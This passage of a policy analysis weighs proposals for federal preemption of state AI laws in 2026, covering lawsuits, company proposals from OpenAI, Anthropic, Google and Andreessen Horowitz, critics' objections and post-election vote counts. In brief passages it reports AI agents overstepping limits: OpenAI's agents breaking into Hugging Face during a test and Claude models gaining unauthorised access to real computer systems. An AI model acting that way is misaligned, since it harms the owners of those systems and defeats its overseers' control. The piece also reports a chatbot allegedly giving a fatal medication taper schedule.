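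Eight state attorneys general also announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Many of their claims resemble ones Meta had recently settled. Ball is therefore right that the law already lets people take AI companies to court.

Plaintiffs suing OpenAI may not win, because the company can again argue that users misused its chatbot, and courts haven't settled how product liability and the duty of care apply to chatbots.

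Lawsuits are also slow compared with how quickly companies replace their models. Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, died around 12 February 2026 after she stopped taking her medication. According to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, her parents claim that GPT-4o gave her a schedule for tapering off it in about 25 days. OpenAI removed the model from consumer ChatGPT on 13 February, and her parents sued on 27 October. They may win damages, and a ruling could affect how companies design later models. But a well-written, enforced state law requiring safeguards in advance might have prevented her death.

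Lawsuits are a weaker substitute for AI laws that address discrimination. A family knows that a relative has died, and it may find the conversations on her phone. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked her unless she receives a notice, and she needs statistics about other applicants to tell whether the software treats women worse than men. Consumer AI laws are meant to supply this information, though New York City's has mostly failed to.

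The right to sue may also be less permanent than the trade implies. Ball expects the common law to work well for the next few years and perhaps much longer, but says the country may eventually need to "profoundly modify" it to have a healthy AI industry. Congress could also weaken the right to sue by accident. The Senate Commerce Committee memo argued that a ban on state laws "regulating" AI would cover common-law claims, because the Supreme Court has read that word broadly. Any trade that relies on lawsuits to replace consumer AI laws would therefore need to preserve those claims expressly, as Ball's draft does.

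## What have companies and advocacy groups asked for, and could either trade pass?

In March 2025 OpenAI and Google asked the Trump administration to support federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, without offering to accept a binding duty in exchange. Eighteen months later OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules. OpenAI and Anthropic now propose versions of the frontier-law trade, and neither asks Congress to override state laws on discrimination or pricing.

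### OpenAI's changing offer

When the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the Commerce Department. Companies that joined would keep the government informed about new capabilities and risks. In return, they would receive classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from state regulations "that focus on frontier model security". His example was SB 1047, which California's governor had vetoed in 2024. A company could have avoided state safety law by joining a programme with no compulsory duties. Lehane also complained about 781 state AI bills of every kind, so he may have wanted broader relief than his example suggests.

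OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, two days before the House draft, offers much more. Frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks, hire independent auditors every year, report critical safety incidents, secure the weights of unreleased models and protect whistleblowers. Once the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had enough expertise, it would evaluate the most capable models before public release. In return, Congress would preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". States could still regulate other subjects, including the protection of young people. OpenAI doesn't mention hiring or lending, but Colorado's law would presumably survive, because algorithmic discrimination isn't a frontier safety risk.

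OpenAI's plan is stronger than the FRONTIER Act in protecting whistleblowers and in letting the government examine a model before its public release. It is weaker on stopping a dangerous release, since CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release. If CAISI missed its evaluation deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty, so an administration could weaken the system by understaffing CAISI.

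OpenAI also conceded less than it appears to, because it would have had to do most of what it offered anyway. California already required a safety framework and incident reports, New York was about to, and the Illinois legislature had just passed a bill requiring audits. Preemption would have protected OpenAI from further requirements in other states.

*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) describes a strategy OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching frontier laws and Congress then adopts the common version. In the post, published on 15 July, Lehane calls the House draft a productive step and warns states against "policy creep". Lehane wants states to keep to safety frameworks, incident reports and audits, and to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

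OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face that same week. The June blueprint might not have required the company to report the break-in, because its proposed reporting rule covers incidents "involving deployed models" and these agents were taking a test. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had gone further and asked California to add rules to SB 53, the state's frontier law. One proposal would make a developer notify any organisation whose security its models had bypassed without permission, if the models had also gained material access to protected systems or confidential information. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act requires this. California could probably still adopt the proposal under the FRONTIER Act, because the Act's bar on state incident-reporting rules covers reports to government bodies, not warnings to victims.

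In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, posted on 9 September, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory national regulation based on what models can do. The post also endorses four California bills, which cover organisations that assess AI risk, AI auditors, companion chatbots for minors, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of them, and says it changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities. Lehane doesn't repeat the request for preemption but refers readers to the June blueprint, which contains it.

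The break-in can't explain the whole change, because OpenAI had accepted compulsory duties in June. The spread of state laws is at least as good an explanation. A company that already has to comply with three state laws gains more from a single national version than from holding out for no rules. OpenAI's support for state bills is harder to explain this way. Its response would be a better test of its intentions if Congress offered preemption with weak federal rules. In September Lehane said OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", which leaves plenty of room for judgement.

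### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) appeared six days after the Senate rejected the moratorium. The company proposed that the largest developers publish a safety framework and a system card for each model, and that the law forbid them to lie about whether they followed the framework. Its example thresholds for a large developer were about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Anthropic wanted the rules to stay "lightweight and flexible" and thought they could work at federal, state or international level, but it took no position on preemption.

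A year later, Anthropic said in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone was no longer enough and asked for a government power to block or deter dangerous releases. Under the detailed proposal in Anthropic (2026), developers would publish a report on their overall risks at least every six months. An independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report and the most capable models would then publish its own review, including any disagreement with the developer's conclusions. The duties would start at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the threshold in the House bill, but only for companies with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending.

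Anthropic argues that Congress should preempt state law only if the federal regime at least matches the strongest measures in this plan. Even then, it wants preemption to cover only the specific functions Congress has taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators. Courts would resolve ambiguity in favour of the states and infer no further preemption. A developer that complied with the federal rules would not be immune from state lawsuits. These conditions address the problem in *Geier*, where the Supreme Court found an implied ceiling despite a savings clause.

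Taken literally, Anthropic's conditions also rule out preemption under the July version of the FRONTIER Act. That bill has no whistleblower protection, which Anthropic wants under any system of enforcement, and the licensed assessors would report to the government and the developer instead of publishing a review. But Anthropic asks for less than the bill does on incident reporting. Anthropic would give developers 15 days to report instead of 72 hours, and would count loss of control as an incident only when somebody is killed or injured. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It might not have had to report them under its own June definition.

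### Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz

Google's request was broader than OpenAI's. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) asked the administration to support preemption of state laws that "affect frontier AI models". Almost any rule on chatbots affects a frontier model, so a clause worded that way could override consumer AI laws along with frontier AI laws. The concern Google stated, a "chaotic patchwork" of state laws on frontier development, was narrower. Google also wanted a single national approach to privacy.

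In exchange, Google proposed a national framework for frontier models that would focus on national security, with protocols the government would develop alongside industry. Google named no specific duty for developers. For products built on AI, it wanted regulators to rely on each sector's existing rules and add new ones only where they could show a need.

Meta's request is harder to compare because the company, unlike OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, had not publicised its proposals when the deadline passed (Meyer, 2025, *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*).

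Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, speaks for what it calls "Little Tech". Its *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* would let Congress govern how companies develop models and let states police harmful uses. States would keep their civil rights, consumer protection and criminal laws, along with lawsuits for injuries, and could keep regulating AI in areas such as insurance and education. The June House draft divides authority in a similar way. But a16z has also asked for federal control over the "performance" of models, which could preempt state rules on what a hiring model or chatbot does in use.

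The roadmap's federal duties are very light. Developers of base models would disclose who built the model, when it came out, the period its training data covers, its intended uses, the languages and types of input it handles, and its licence terms. The roadmap compares this to a nutrition label. A developer could complete the label without disclosing whether the model helps people make weapons. A federal technical office might test for such capabilities, but developers would not have to provide a safety framework, incident reports or audits. The proposals on children go further, requiring companies to get parental consent for users under 13 and to give parents controls over teenagers' use.

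Andreessen Horowitz argues that a startup has to take engineers off its product to comply with each new state law, while a large company can absorb the cost. That is a reasonable complaint about Colorado's documentation duties or California's training data law, which cover small developers. It is a weak objection to the main duties in the state frontier laws, which apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A startup would therefore gain much more from the June draft, which covered models of every size, than from the FRONTIER Act.

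### The $600 billion estimate

Trevor Wagener, chief economist at the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, Broadband Breakfast reports. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue, because he expects businesses to adopt AI faster without state rules. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

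Federal taxes take in about 17% of national output, so $561 billion in revenue implies around $3.3 trillion in additional output over ten years. Those assumptions therefore require current or future state AI laws to be holding back the economy by that much. Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, but states enacted only 131. In Bullock's view that year, the laws in effect placed no significant burden on developers or deployers. Future laws could be more burdensome, but then the estimate depends largely on predicting what 50 legislatures will do.

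The number is also a poor argument for the FRONTIER Act. A bank or hospital deciding whether to adopt AI might worry about having to explain automated decisions and offer human review, but it has little reason to care whether OpenAI publishes a safety framework. If Wagener is right, most of the savings would come from overriding rules on the use of AI, and the frontier-law trade leaves those rules in place.

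On a panel on 1 December, CCIA president Matt Schruers gave a more concrete example of the burden of differing state laws. He said that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports his warning that smaller firms might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. The age-verification problem is real, but both trades would probably leave it unsolved, because the FRONTIER Act exempts laws that protect minors and Ball's list doesn't include age checks.

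### What do the critics object to?

Safety groups object to the ceiling more than to the idea of a trade. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) opposes the July bill's preemption clause but would accept narrow preemption under a strong federal law. It says a bill that fails its minimum conditions should not displace any state frontier law. One condition is that the government must supply independent assessments at first, because the private market for them doesn't exist yet. Government-approved private assessors could take over gradually. The FRONTIER Act would instead displace state audit laws first and then wait for that market to develop.

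Bullock similarly called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so broad. His position is close enough to ARI's and Anthropic's that a bill with stronger federal duties and narrower preemption might win over much of the safety side.

Stronger frontier rules wouldn't address the objections of consumer and civil rights groups. According to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*, J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said the June draft did nothing about algorithmic discrimination, consumer fraud, AI companions, deepfakes or harm to young people's mental health. He accused Congress of taking away the states' tools and relying on federal systems that don't exist yet. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference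 on Civil and Human Rights warned that faulty AI would lock people out of jobs, housing and health care.

Branch was right that the draft offered nothing on these subjects, apart from what its general research and workforce provisions might contribute. But his claim about the states' tools was too broad. States could still have regulated how employers and landlords use AI, but they would have lost the power to require developers to test a model for bias before selling it.

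The 203 state lawmakers who signed the June letter worried about the same loss. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* quotes their examples, including laws about models trained on copyrighted works or child abuse material, and laws to keep developers from building AI that discriminates against workers or homebuyers. They also feared companies would use the clause in court to challenge laws Congress hadn't meant to displace.

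This fear is credible because a company can benefit from a lawsuit before it wins. New York paused enforcement of its pricing law while a judge considered the retailers' challenge, and Colorado agreed to suspend its AI law after xAI sued. A federal preemption clause would give companies another argument for delay. Even under the narrower July bill, they could argue over the undefined word "new" or the broad reference to safety incidents.

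Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, told reporters that preemption made the draft "illegitimate as a democratic matter", because people must be able to respond to AI as it develops. Her objection would apply to a federal ceiling even if the federal rules were excellent. But Congress is elected too, and many accepted federal laws limit what states can do.

Opinion polls have so far added little evidence. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, released surveys on the day the June draft came out. In Obernolte's district, 56% of respondents opposed his "efforts to weaken California's AI laws governing catastrophic risk", and 63% in Trahan's district gave the same answer about their state's laws. This wording presupposes that the laws would become weaker, which is the point in dispute.

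Obernolte and Trahan responded mainly by revising the bill's text. When they released the June draft, Obernolte said they wanted to hear from experts and the public before introducing a bill. Trahan defended the draft as a way to hold the most powerful systems to account "without smothering American innovation". The July bill's narrower preemption clause and its exemption for laws that protect minors gave the consumer groups much of what they wanted. The bill still has no rules on discrimination, but its sponsors can say it doesn't need any because it leaves the states' rules in place.

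The redrafting helped the safety groups less, as it removed the June draft's whistleblower protections and its time limit on preemption. Trahan's November rewrite would meet their objection to the ceiling, but Obernolte hasn't signed on to it.

### Why each trade loses votes

Under the consumer-law trade, Democrats would give up laws that consumer and civil rights groups care about in return for federal duties much like those that California, New York and Illinois already impose. For many Democrats, the only gain for their own states would be that the duties also covered any developers the three states missed. The trade would also divide Democrats from groups that helped them defeat the moratorium. It appeals more to Republicans, though some would object. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, planned to go ahead with consumer AI protections despite Trump's opposition to state AI laws, according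 to The Daily Upside. Nearly 300 state lawmakers had signed a South Carolina Republican's letter against preemption.

The frontier-law trade, by contrast, gives some Republicans little reason to support it. In 2025, House Republicans voted for a moratorium that covered both state consumer AI laws and state frontier laws. Republicans who consider rules on algorithmic discrimination the main burden on AI would get no relief from the FRONTIER Act, and they would also have to vote for federal audits, a new under secretary and a power to stop a model's release. Three House Republicans nevertheless sponsored the bill.

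Business support isn't assured either. The Washington Examiner reported that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the June draft. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill.

The July bill could lose votes on both sides, because a Democrat who distrusts the ceiling has reason to oppose it too. Trahan's floor would satisfy more Democrats, but developers would still face stricter state frontier safety laws and every state consumer AI law, so a Republican who wanted a single national rule would have little reason to vote for it.

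### What the 2026 election changed

In November 2026 Democrats won a Senate majority of 56 to 44. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' House majority at 259 to 173 or more. Trump remained president, so he could veto any bill the new Congress passed. The table uses those numbers and assumes every member votes.

| | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees | Democrats needed if every Republican agrees |
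|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 | 45 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 4 | 16 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 | Not relevant if Trump supports the bill |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 | Not relevant if Trump supports the bill |

The consumer-law trade has become much harder to pass. Before the election, Bullock estimated that Republicans would need votes from seven Democratic senators. They would now need 16. Democratic leaders will also decide which bills come to a vote, and they are unlikely to choose one that overrides state civil rights protections unless it provides national protections in return, which would make it a different trade from Ball's.

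A frontier-law trade has more support in Congress but still needs Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. He might sign something like the July bill, which would stop states from setting several kinds of rules on frontier developers, part of what he asked for in his March framework. The administration has also become less hostile to federal involvement in frontier safety. In July it was working on a system for testing the most capable models' cyber abilities, according to Lehane. A bill with a federal floor would suit Democrats best, but Trump would be most likely to veto it because it would let states such as California and Illinois keep frontier rules stricter than the federal ones.

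Republican votes for an override would have to come from members like those in the House's new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose co-chairs include Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The caucus has more than two dozen members, and it might not supply the 31 votes needed even if all of them were Republicans.

The election also made it easier for Democrats to wait. They gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. If Congress does nothing, those states can pass frontier AI laws, which gives AI companies a stronger reason to want preemption and Democrats a reason to demand more in exchange. Leicht had advised safety advocates to settle early because he expected their position to weaken, but the election result suggests it has strengthened, at least for now.

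But voters may not want Democrats to wait. In an NBC exit poll, more than half said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidates. A new majority that wants to show results could pass its own frontier rules without a preemption clause and dare Trump to veto them. It could also stall over which committee should write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI, and some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their authority.

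### Could Congress pass a law within a year?

OpenAI wanted Congress to act before it adjourned at the end of 2026. By early December, the FRONTIER Act's two main sponsors still had not agreed on the rewrite. The fight over the year-end defence bill, which might have included an AI provision, was mostly about selling chips to China.

Fiefia, Schruers and Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, discussed the next Congress on the 1 December panel. Their differences show why even people who want more oversight of AI struggle to agree on a bill. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. That division is close to the frontier-law trade, but he opposes even a three-year preemption period, which he called "a lifetime in AI," and plans to reintroduce his Utah frontier bill.

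Schruers said the question was whether the country had a harmonised national approach, and that preemption was not an objective in itself. He didn't rule out audits, but wanted Congress first to define what they would measure, perhaps with help from international standards bodies. A federal floor would not give him the single standard he wants, since each state could still add to it.

Butler proposed an alternative to both trades. Congress would match the strongest state protections in a national law, and courts would set aside a state rule only where it directly conflicted with the federal one. If the federal law were strong enough, states might have little to add, so companies would get much of the uniformity they want without a broad preemption clause. But companies have little reason to trust states not to add more rules, because state frontier laws have been changing rapidly.

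According to Keith, none of the three predicted a comprehensive law within a year. Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass one in that time. Butler hoped for new momentum but didn't expect a bill to be signed by then. Schruers, whose members have the most to gain from a national standard, expected some federal movement but doubted how comprehensive it would be. A bill on a narrower subject, such as incident reporting, might have a better chance because each party would have to give up less.
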